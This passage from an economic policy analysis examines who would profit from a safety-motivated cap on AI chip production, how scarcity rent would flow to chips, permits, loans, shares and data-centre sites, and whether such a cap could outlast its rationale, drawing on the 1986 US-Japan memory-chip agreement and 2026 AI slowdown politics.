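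A chip cap would also produce full-price buyers much faster than a taxi cap, because a medallion can stay with its first owner for decades. Owners of chips already in service when a cap begins would make a transitional gain, but five years later those chips would all be obsolete, and their replacements would have cost the higher price. Each of these buyers would have much less at stake than a taxi driver who had bought a permanent right.

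Permits to make chips can be worth even more than permits to run them. Suppose a manufacturer has a permanent right to make one chip a year and can charge whatever buyers will pay. Each chip sells for $43,295 more than it would without the cap, so the right is worth $43,295 / 0.05, or about $866,000. The right keeps five chips in service at any time, which together carry about $134,000 of scarcity value. The manufacturer therefore holds 87 per cent of the total scarcity value, and the chip owners hold the other 13 per cent.

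The government could instead auction the right to make each year's chips. A manufacturer would pay about $43,000 for the right to make one chip and recover the money when it sold the chip. If the cap ended, chip owners would be the main private losers. With ten million chips in use, they would lose about $270 billion, whereas ending a cap with permanent permits would destroy $2 trillion of value. One-year permits to run chips would cut the loss to $95 billion at most, because the rent would go into the price of the permit instead of the price of the chip. Owners would then worry about the price of next year's permit.

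The gap between chips and permanent permits narrows if buyers doubt that the cap will last. With a 10 per cent chance of repeal each year, a permanent permit would be worth $67,000 and a new chip would carry $36,000 of scarcity value. This risk would cut the permit's price by two-thirds but the chip's premium by only about a sixth, because most of the chip's scarcity value comes from the next few years. Investors would have good reason to doubt that a cap would last if a government had introduced it as a temporary safety measure.

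### If chips become obsolete faster

Five years is only a guess at how long a chip stays useful. Nvidia says its most specialised chips can earn money for a decade, according to Gulf Times' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026). Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?* says faster models displace a GPU, the most common type of AI chip, after two or three years. New models arrive quickly. Nvidia plans a new version of its current Vera Rubin platform for 2027 and another platform for 2028, according to Kerravala's *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (2026).

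| Useful life | Scarcity value of a new chip | Scarcity value of the average chip | Notice needed to avoid any loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $27,000 | $18,000 | 3 years |
| 5 years | $43,000 | $27,000 | 5 years |
| 10 years | $77,000 | $46,000 | 10 years |

These figures assume that a chip earns the full premium until it stops being useful. More likely, it would earn less each year as newer chips outperformed it. If the premium fell by 30 per cent a year, the scarcity value of a new chip with a five-year life would be $25,000 instead of $43,000.

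Faster obsolescence wouldn't reduce the value of a permanent permit, because its owner could use it for a newer chip. It could even raise the permit's value. If a permit covered one chip of any kind, and better chips raised the rent by 3 per cent a year, the permit in the example would be worth $500,000.

A cap would also slow obsolescence, since owners who can't get enough new chips would keep their old ones running. This makes the shortest estimates less plausible under a tight cap.

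Prices might take some time to fall after a cap ended if the industry had shrunk to fit it, because a new chip factory takes two to four years to build. If the premium lasted another three years and then vanished, a new chip would lose $16,000 of its scarcity value and the average chip about $5,000, even with no notice from the government. The loss would be larger if manufacturers had idle factories they could restart quickly.

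### The shortage of 2026

Chip buyers have recently faced a shortage that works much like a cap, though no law imposed it. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the American think tank CNAS, finds that chip production has replaced electricity as the tightest limit on new computing power. TSMC and the main memory manufacturers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, partly because they remembered building too much after the pandemic. By November 2025, TSMC's chief executive was saying demand for its advanced chips was about three times what it could make.

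Older chips show the effect most clearly, because their rents normally fall when better ones arrive. The H100, released in 2022, rented for $3.28 an hour in early September 2026, 22 per cent more than a month before, according to *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). Companies that couldn't get enough of the latest chips were apparently renting old ones instead. In November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that customers were renewing long leases on chips of that generation at up to twice the original price. Rents for the B300, a much newer chip, had risen by more than 60 per cent since its launch, according to *直击英伟达财报电话会* (王 and 谭, 2026).

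The example's premium of $10,000 a year comes to $1.14 an hour for a chip that is always in use. This is plausible, since the H100's rent rose by 59 cents an hour in that month alone. The exact figures are uncertain, and measures differ. In mid-October the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in one index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). On 28 November the B200 was at $9.52 an hour and the B300 at $10.85 by another measure, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

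Chip rents rose even though using AI got cheaper. Kress said the price of a token, the unit of text that AI companies charge for, had fallen by nearly 60 per cent since May. She thinks the lower price led people to use AI so much more that they needed more computing power overall. If she is right, better software could raise the rent on chips under a cap, because each chip would do more useful work.

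Chip owners haven't received all of the gain from the shortage. Memory manufacturers took a share, as the prices of some types of computer memory rose by more than 600 per cent in 2025. Nvidia charges all its customers the same price and, when it schedules deliveries, checks that they have funding and a data centre ready. If demand exceeds supply at that price, the customers who get chips pay less than the chips are worth, like people who reach the front of the queue for a price-controlled permit.

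If a legal cap kept chip output below what factories could produce, memory would stop being the bottleneck and its price should fall. The rent would then go to whoever had the right to make chips, or to chip owners if manufacturers kept their prices down. A cap that factories can't reach creates no rent of its own. CNAS estimates that production of AI computing power has recently grown more than threefold a year, so Plan A's limit of fourfold growth might have made no difference in 2026.

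### Leases and loans

A company that rents chips can also be a full-price buyer. In November 2026, lenders backed a $43 billion deal to supply SpaceX with Nvidia chips (Morales, 2026, *Lenders back SpaceX's $43 billion Nvidia GPU deal*). Another company buys the chips, and SpaceX makes quarterly payments to use them under a five-year "hell-or-high-water" lease, which requires it to keep paying whatever happens.

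If a cap began in the second year of a lease like this, the tenant would benefit, because it would keep paying the old rent while everyone else's rose. But if a tenant signed under the cap and the cap ended a year later, the tenant would owe four more years of payments, each including $10,000 per chip for a scarcity that no longer existed. The chips' owner would lose little until the lease ran out, provided the tenant could pay.

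Lenders have become much more comfortable with chips as security. In August 2023 the cloud company CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion against them. Interest on such loans was then about 14 per cent, according to Wing VC's *How the GPU Became Collateral* (2026), and by 2026 the best borrowers paid 2.25 percentage points above a benchmark rate.

Chicago Booth reports that specialist computing companies have borrowed about $35 billion directly against chips and other assets. In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone set up a company to borrow another $35 billion, buy chips with it and lease them to the AI developer Anthropic. Two months later, Nvidia and several financiers announced a $500 billion financing plan that relies on chip-backed loans. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects the AI industry's total debt needs to exceed every other American asset-backed market soon.

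Lenders don't collect scarcity rent, but they can lend more when scarcity raises the price of a chip. Suppose a chip costs $73,000 under a cap and would cost $30,000 without one, and a bank lends the buyer 80 per cent of the price, or about $58,000. If the cap ended the next day and the buyer went bankrupt, the bank could sell the chip for only $30,000. The bank would lose about $28,000, and the buyer would lose the roughly $15,000 of its own money that it had paid.

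The bank's exposure shouldn't last as long as it did with taxis, where some loans ran for 50 years. A lender who knows that a chip will be obsolete in five years will want most of the money back by then. Lenders might still become careless about how much they lend. Bankers currently doubt that chips are good long-term security. The guarantees Nvidia first offered would, in some deals, have covered no more than 25 per cent of the chips' residual value, and bankers want stronger ones. Under a cap, used chips would be easier to sell at a good price, so lenders might stop asking for so much protection, as taxi lenders did while medallion prices were rising.

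For now, lenders rely more on customers' contracts than on the chips. CoreWeave borrows at 2.25 percentage points above the benchmark rate when its customer is a giant technology company and 4.5 to 5.5 points above when the customer is weaker, for broadly the same hardware. The cloud company Lambda borrowed $1.0 billion in October 2026 at 6.78 per cent, backed by contracts with two financially strong customers (Global Data Center Hub, *How Contracts Turn GPUs Into Investment-Grade Debt*, 2026). If a cap ended during such a contract, the customer would still owe the high price, and the lender would lose money only if the customer stopped paying.

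In the Anthropic deal, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has also promised to cover the shortfall if Anthropic stops paying and the chips sell for less than the debt. Chicago Booth warns that this promise would be weakest in a collapse of AI demand, when Broadcom's own business would be in trouble. The end of a cap would probably be less dangerous for the lenders, because Broadcom could sell more chips just as the old ones lost their value.

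Many people could have money in these deals without knowing it. According to the same analysis, the first losses in a general crisis of AI debt would fall on private-credit funds, whose investors are mainly pension plans and endowments. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan, Citi Seek Investors for AI Loan Credit-Risk Transfers* (2026) reports that the two banks want to keep their AI loans but pass part of the possible losses to other investors.

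### Shares in chipmakers and AI companies

Like a permanent permit, a share has no expiry date, so its price can include scarcity rents that investors expect decades from now. But a cap wouldn't necessarily raise the price of a chipmaker's shares.

In the earlier example market, competing sellers make no extra profit without a cap and $900 a year under a cap of 30 units. A single seller would choose to sell 30 units even without a cap, since that is the most profitable amount. A cap of 20 units would reduce its profit to $800.

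Nvidia has competitors, but it is closer to the single seller than a food-cart owner is. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, it kept 74.8 per cent of its revenue after paying the direct costs of its products. It reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion, 110 per cent more than a year earlier, and it expects total revenue to grow by about 75 per cent in its 2028 financial year. Its shareholders have presumably paid for some of that expected growth, so a cap tight enough to prevent it could lower the share price even if each chip sold for more.

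Nvidia has also promised to buy $390 billion of supplies, up from $279 billion a quarter earlier, mainly because of multi-year memory orders. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) puts the company's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. Under a tight cap, Nvidia might have to pay for memory it couldn't use.

If the government gave manufacturers free permanent production permits, they would receive most of the scarcity value, which could outweigh these losses. People who bought shares afterwards, including workers whose pension funds own a bit of every large company, would pay full price for that value. If the government instead auctioned the permits each year, the treasury would collect the scarcity value, and the main effect on shareholders would be the lost sales.

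AI companies would gain from a cap as owners of chips and lose as buyers. Google has about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). Under a cap, its existing chips would become more valuable, and a new competitor would have to pay more for chips. But Google also wants more chips than it can get. When computing power runs short, AI companies have to restrict their customers' use, cut research or train smaller models.

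An early lead in computing power can also reinforce itself. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a developer with better models gets more customers and better tools for building the next models. A cap might therefore give today's leaders an advantage that outlasted their present chips, and investors would pay for that advantage in the share price. Nobody could separate this part of the price from the rest with much confidence. Congress could pay tobacco quota owners a fixed sum per pound, but a government that wanted to compensate these shareholders would have no similar unit.

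### Data-centre sites and power contracts

A cap on chips would hurt the owners of data-centre sites, just as a cap on food carts would hurt someone who rents out garages for them. People pay for data-centre buildings and power connections in order to run chips there.

Sites with electricity have recently been very valuable. Phillips-Robins and colleagues model a 100-megawatt American data centre worth about $10 billion over its life. A one-year delay costs its owner about $550 million, so a company should be willing to pay at least double the usual price of electricity to start a year sooner. But if a cap kept the company waiting for chips, the early power connection would be worth little, and site owners who had expected to choose their tenants might have to compete for them.

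Companies have committed a lot of money to sites that aren't yet in use. The five largest cloud companies have signed leases worth about $675 billion that haven't started. OpenAI plans to rent nine buildings with a capacity of about 4.25 gigawatts on one Ohio site for 20 years. Nvidia has agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for the project, and its obligation for each building begins when that building is ready for use. If a cap left OpenAI without enough chips to fill the buildings, the company could owe rent on empty space for much longer than any chip lasts.

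The owner of a half-empty site would lose when the cap began and gain when it ended. Someone who bought the site cheaply in between would profit from repeal. Electricity contracts are probably less exposed than buildings, because other industries can use the power, though perhaps not at the price an AI company had agreed to pay.

Some sites would keep their value. A building full of working chips could keep its tenant, and owners would probably run old chips for longer. Meta already plans to keep some older data centres open beyond their intended life because it can't get new servers fast enough. Old chips need more electricity for the same work, so demand for power would fall less than the supply of new chips. If Nvidia kept selling chips at a fixed price to customers with buildings and power ready, the owner of a finished site would also have a better chance of getting chips for less than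 they were worth. A licensing scheme like Plan A's could also make sites more valuable if governments approved too few data centres, because owners of approved sites would then collect a scarcity rent on the sites themselves.

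## Could a chip cap outlive its safety rationale?

The owners of scarce chips, permits and approved sites might all want a cap to continue after the danger that justified it had passed. For them to get their way, five things would have to be true:

1. The cap keeps the supply of chips below demand, so it creates scarcity rent.
2. The rent becomes part of the price of assets that last for years.
3. The owners of those assets would lose more than they gained if the cap ended.
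4. They have more political influence than the people who would gain.
5. The cap continues until somebody decides to end it, and nobody can easily show that ending it is safe.

Each of these is plausible for some kinds of chip cap, but the argument needs all five. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five were true would be only about a third. A cap could also last too long because officials were afraid to end it, even if asset owners did nothing to defend it.

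### Rents that last

Plan A's limit of fourfold growth a year might have been too high to create any rent in 2026. Buyers can bypass even a tight cap, as taxi passengers did, and chips from a country outside the agreement would be an obvious substitute.

The rent would also depend on the other safety rules. While governments forbid large training runs, nobody will pay for chips to do them. If researchers showed that such training had become safe and governments allowed it again, demand for chips would jump while the cap still limited production. The rent could therefore be highest just after the cap lost its safety rationale. Holders would then have more to defend, although the cap would also cost chip buyers more.

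The rent becomes part of the price of a lasting asset mainly if governments create permanent permits. In the earlier example, each permit was worth $200,000, while the premium on a new chip was about $43,000. Company share prices could also include the rent for years. A 1986 deal between the United States and Japan raised the price of memory chips, and shares in American chipmakers rose unusually fast on several days of important news about it, according to a study cited in *Trade Policies and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin, 1996). Anyone who bought the shares afterwards paid for some of the expected gains.

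### Holders who are also buyers

A taxi driver needs one medallion and never has to replace it, but a company that runs AI models has to keep buying chips. Scarcity therefore makes the company's existing chips more valuable and its next ones more expensive.

Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips of mixed ages, and scarcity adds an average of $27,000 to the value of each. If the cap ended without notice and prices fell at once, those chips would lose $2.7 billion in value. But each new chip would cost $43,000 less, so the company would save $4.3 billion if it bought another 100,000 in the following year.

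| New chips bought in the first year | Lost on existing chips | Saved on new chips | Net effect of lifting the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2.7 billion | 0 | −$2.7 billion |
| 20,000 | $2.7 billion | $0.9 billion | −$1.8 billion |
| 62,000 | $2.7 billion | $2.7 billion | 0 |
| 100,000 | $2.7 billion | $4.3 billion | +$1.6 billion |

A company that only replaced its worn-out chips would buy about 20,000 a year, and its savings would make up for the loss in just over three years. A growing company would recover sooner. If the world's computing power tripled every year, a company that kept pace would each year buy twice as much as it already owned.

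This calculation assumes that the company's income stays the same. A company that rents out chips would pay $43,000 less for each new one, but it would also lose rent worth $43,000 today over the chip's life. These would cancel out, leaving it with the $2.7 billion loss. An AI developer would keep only part of the saving, because competition would force it to pass the rest on to customers. The strongest defenders of a cap should therefore be companies that specialise in renting out chips, their lenders, and anyone who owns a permanent permit.

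A developer might still support the cap because the cap keeps rivals short of chips. Suppose the company in the example sells $40 billion of AI services a year and makes a 40 per cent profit on them. If cheap chips let a rival take a tenth of its customers, the company would lose $1.6 billion of profit a year, which would cancel its first-year gain from lifting the cap. But the loss on existing chips happens only once. If the company kept buying 100,000 chips a year, it would be better off with the cap in later years only if it would otherwise lose more than a quarter of its customers.

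How much a cap would hold rivals back depends on how the chips are allocated. At an auction, a rich newcomer could outbid an established company. It would have a harder time if manufacturers rationed the chips themselves. Irwin thinks Japanese producers probably favoured long-standing customers during the memory shortage of the late 1980s.

### How computer makers fought dear memory chips

That shortage is a useful test of how large companies behave when a government deal makes chips expensive. By the mid-1980s Japanese companies dominated the market for DRAM, the chips computers use as working memory, and most American producers had stopped making them. American chipmakers accused the Japanese companies of dumping, or selling below cost. Faced with heavy import duties, Japan agreed in 1986 to stop the dumping and to help foreign companies win about a fifth of the Japanese chip market.

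Under the agreement, the US Commerce Department calculated a minimum price for each Japanese company every quarter. The agreement did not fix a quantity, but Japan's trade ministry pressed the companies to reduce output and exports until prices reached those levels, so the effect was much like a cap. By late September 1986, the American price of a standard memory chip had almost doubled. Chips were cheaper in Asia, and stories spread of traders flying them to Canada or Mexico and smuggling them into the United States. A car boot could hold about 25,000 chips, enough to make a single trip worth more than $40,000.

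Better data soon brought the minimum prices down, but in 1988 demand for computers surged while production was still restricted. A chip that cost about $2.20 at the end of 1986 cost $3.50 two years later, when it should have been getting cheaper. The economist Kenneth Flamm estimated that expensive chips added more than $100 to the price of a $600 personal computer, according to Reason's *When the Chips Are Down*.

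Much of the gain went to the Japanese companies that the agreement was meant to restrain. In 1988 they made about $1.2 billion in profit from one newer type of memory chip. The main American winners were Texas Instruments and Micron, whose sales rose sixfold in two years. South Korean producers, whom the agreement didn't cover, used the high prices to expand, and Samsung later became the world's largest DRAM maker. Irwin quotes a rough estimate that American producers gained $260 million, foreign producers gained $835 million, and buyers lost $1.2 billion.

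Computer makers complained immediately but took more than two years to organise. Their main trade association also represented chipmakers and was too divided to lead a campaign. In early 1989 the heads of IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem founded a separate group, which other companies could join for $50,000. It opposed any extension of the agreement, which was due to expire in 1991. American trade negotiators told the chipmakers and computer makers to settle their differences before talks with Japan began. In October 1990 the two industries jointly proposed to drop the minimum prices and keep the target for foreign sales in Japan. The new five-year agreement of June 1991 did both.

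IBM was the world's largest chip producer in the mid-1980s. It made chips for its own computers but also bought many, so it wanted low prices. It might still have welcomed a shortage, which would have hurt its many competitors that made no chips more than it hurt IBM. Instead, it helped lead the opposition. This is some evidence that a big chip owner will act as a buyer, though IBM also had large investments in Japan and good reason to avoid a trade dispute.

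The minimum prices lasted less than five years, a short time compared with New York's taxi cap or Europe's milk quotas. But high prices partly outlasted the controls. American memory prices stayed well above the estimated minimums even after the Japanese ministry began intervening less in 1989. There is some evidence that producers had learned to hold back output together. Only a few companies make AI chips and their components, so lifting a chip cap might not bring prices down quickly either.

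### Large buyers and ordinary voters

Taxi passengers and milk drinkers rarely campaign against a cap because it costs each of them so little. A company that pays an extra $4.3 billion for a year's supply of chips has a strong reason to lobby against the cap and can afford to do so. Nvidia might join the buyers if the cap kept it from growing. In this respect, chip caps look much less likely to create a trap than the older caps do.

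But large buyers could settle for less than repeal. If the government promised an AI company enough chips for its own needs, the company would have little reason to help competitors that were still short of chips. The computer makers of 1989 could not easily get separate deals, because they all bought from the same few Japanese producers. Under a licensing system, officials could satisfy the biggest buyers one at a time.

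Ordinary voters might also like the cap for reasons unrelated to safety. ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that Americans from both parties increasingly worry about the farmland, water and electricity that data centres use. Someone whose utility bill had risen because of a nearby data centre might see no reason to allow more chips, however safe AI had become.

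Plan A's dividend from permit sales would give every voter a direct financial interest in keeping chips scarce. In the earlier market with a cap of 40 units, customers gain $1,000 and holders lose $800 when the cap ends. If the customers were also the holders, they would be $200 better off on average without the cap. But their dividend would stop at once, while lower prices might arrive slowly and mostly help people who used a lot of AI. The dividend could therefore make the cap much harder to end than if a few companies held the permits.

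### Deciding that the danger has passed

The semiconductor agreement had a five-year term, so its supporters had to win a new decision to continue it in 1991 and again in 1996. The deadline gave computer makers an opportunity to contest it. If a chip cap had no end date, its opponents would have to win a new decision to end it.

The two countries' chipmakers disagreed in 1996 about whether the agreement had achieved its aims, even though they had a deadline and good statistics. Makimoto, who led the Japanese industry's team, recalls that ten hours of talks in Vancouver that July left the two sides further apart. The Japanese argued that governments could withdraw because foreign companies had won well over 20 per cent of the Japanese market and dumping had stopped. The Americans accepted that the market had opened but feared that if the agreement lapsed, the market would close again and dumping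 might return.

The Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S., Japan Far Apart in Chip Talks* (1996) that the main dispute was over whether governments should keep monitoring foreign companies' share of the Japanese market. The old agreement expired at the end of July. Two days later, Clinton (1996), in *Statement on the Japan-United States Semiconductor Agreement*, praised a successor that provided for monitoring and market access. The minimum prices did not return.

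The American industry's argument could justify keeping almost any successful limit forever. If a limit has worked, its supporters can always say that the problem will come back without it, and sometimes they will be right.

With AI it would be even harder to know, because nobody can measure danger the way trade officials measure market share. Suppose people think there is a 50 per cent chance that AI is still dangerous. Suppose also that under the cap, dangerous AI would cause a disaster in one year out of a hundred and safe AI never would. After ten years without a disaster, the chance that AI was still dangerous would still be 47.5 per cent. The better a cap prevents disasters, the less people can learn from their absence.

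*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests two ways to make such decisions less arbitrary. A government could adjust its limits on AI companies as it measured what their models can do. Or it could require each company to keep its risk, as estimated by independent assessors, below a threshold, such as a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe a month. Lifland and colleagues prefer the risk threshold in principle but warn that risk estimates are subjective, which leaves more room for government malice or incompetence. Capabilities are easier to measure, but a very capable system might be safe or dangerous.

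Officials would have their own reasons to wait. An official who lifted the cap too early might take the blame for a catastrophe, while few people would notice what they had missed if the cap lasted five years too long. Government agencies can also become attached to a policy they didn't want at first, even when they own nothing that would lose value if it ended. Irwin describes how American agencies that had opposed the 1986 agreement later backed strong measures to enforce it because they feared for the government's credibility.

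Under the draft international agreement, Washington and Beijing would both have to consent to end a production cap that had no expiry date. Suppose they review the cap every three years and each has a 50 per cent chance of agreeing to end it, whatever the other decides. Both would agree at only one review in four, so lifting the cap would take 12 years on average. A single government with the same chance of agreeing would take six. Permit holders who wanted to keep the cap would need to persuade only one government.

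Either government might also refuse to lift the cap for strategic reasons. In one scenario in Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, American computing power reaches seven times what Chinese firms have in 2027, and the ratio falls to five or three by 2030. A cap that made both countries grow at the same rate would preserve the American lead, so Washington might want to keep it. In another scenario, with stricter export controls and slow growth in Chinese chipmaking, the ratio rises to 17. Beijing would then have more reason to keep the cap. If one country kept refusing to lift it, the other might eventually leave the agreement or cheat.

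### The reaction to slowdown proposals in 2026

So far, few governments have wanted to slow AI. In July 2026, according to Lifland and colleagues, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

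President Donald Trump played down the need for checks the next day. He blamed the warnings on "negative forces" and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC News. House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted some guardrails but did not want America to lose its lead over China. Within days, Trump called the campaign a conspiracy that benefits China, and Chinese state media called it an American containment strategy (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). European governments said that halting AI was not an option.

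China has some reason to be suspicious. As Rhodium Group explains, if AI is dangerous enough to need speed limits, the United States can safely slow down only if China does too. This is an argument for stricter controls on the chips China can buy.

The leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. On 30 November, Amodei and others asked for stronger limits. Amodei's plan would let the government block training or releases and require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop the next. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, reported on 2 December that there were still no new laws. The main measures they describe concern models, not chip production, and would not create permits that companies could sell.

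Critics nevertheless accused the companies of seeking an advantage. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies could absorb the rules' fixed costs but startups couldn't. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had acknowledged that the company's support for regulation brought such accusations.

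A company can sincerely believe in a danger and also profit from rules against it. The economist Bruce Yandle compared such situations to American bans on Sunday alcohol sales, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because the bans increased their own sales. Some of what happened in 2026 doesn't fit the accusation well. Anthropic delayed part of its next model's training by six weeks, according to VandeHei and Allen, which presumably hurt its business. Other large developers worked against regulation. Fortune (2026) reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg joined Sacks in May in lobbying Trump against an executive order on AI, which Trump didn't sign.

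A chip cap could make the motives behind safety warnings harder to judge. A company with permits worth billions would have a strong reason to say that AI was still dangerous, and it might employ many of the people best qualified to assess that claim. One partial test would be whether the company still supported the cap after the government started auctioning the permits every year.

The politics of 2026 may not be a good guide to politics under a cap. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) thought major safety legislation unlikely before a serious incident. If an incident did lead to a chip cap, its opponents would already have lost one political fight, and the public might be too frightened to reconsider for years.

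### Ending a cap too early

A cap could also end while AI was still dangerous. Chip buyers would save the same $43,000 a chip if the cap ended, whether or not the danger had passed. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that Plan A itself estimates a roughly 48 per cent chance that its agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Friedman argues that inspectors can find out whether a country is obeying an agreement but can't give it a reason to stay when its leaders or its relative power change. Taiwan, South Korea and other countries in the chip industry would also demand a share of the profits.

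The paper's estimate implies a risk of about 6.3 per cent a year. If buyers expected any such failure to end the scarcity rent, a permanent permit would sell for about $88,000 instead of $200,000. Permit holders therefore have less to defend when a cap looks fragile, which could make it more fragile. If people become confident that the cap will last, as they did with tobacco quotas, permits become more valuable and holders fight harder to keep it. This could make a cap more likely to end very early or very late, even if nearly everyone would prefer it to end when the danger does.

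People who expect AI to cause human extinction would reasonably accept a cap that lasted several years too long. But Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, many people would die for each unnecessary year that a cap held back that work.

### Holders as guardians of the cap

If a cap is more likely to end too early than too late, permit holders' resistance to lifting it could be useful. A chip cap for safety would protect everyone, but few people would organise to defend it. Permit holders would, because they would have money at stake. A government might create valuable permits so that a later government would find the cap hard to abandon.

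Permit owners would be defending their rent, which might require a different cap from the one that safety requires. In the earlier market, if the danger turned out to be worse than expected and the government cancelled permits to cut the cap from 30 units to 20, the holders' total rent would fall from $900 to $800, giving them a reason to oppose the cut. Such opposition matters because better algorithms would probably force governments to tighten a chip cap over time. Owners of existing chips would be more reliable supporters of a tighter cap, since stricter limits on new production would make their chips more valuable.

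Companies that profit from a limit may also break it. Memory chips provided as much as 60 per cent of Texas Instruments' profits in 1988, yet its Japanese operation was reportedly among the least cooperative in cutting output. A producer gains most when its competitors cut output and it doesn't. Similarly, an AI company could support a chip cap in public and still buy smuggled chips. If scarcity added $43,000 to the value of each chip, it would add $4.3 million to the value of a shipment of 100.

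Holders of permanent permits would have as much reason to oppose lifting the cap after the danger had passed as before, while holders of expiring permits would have less to lose each year.
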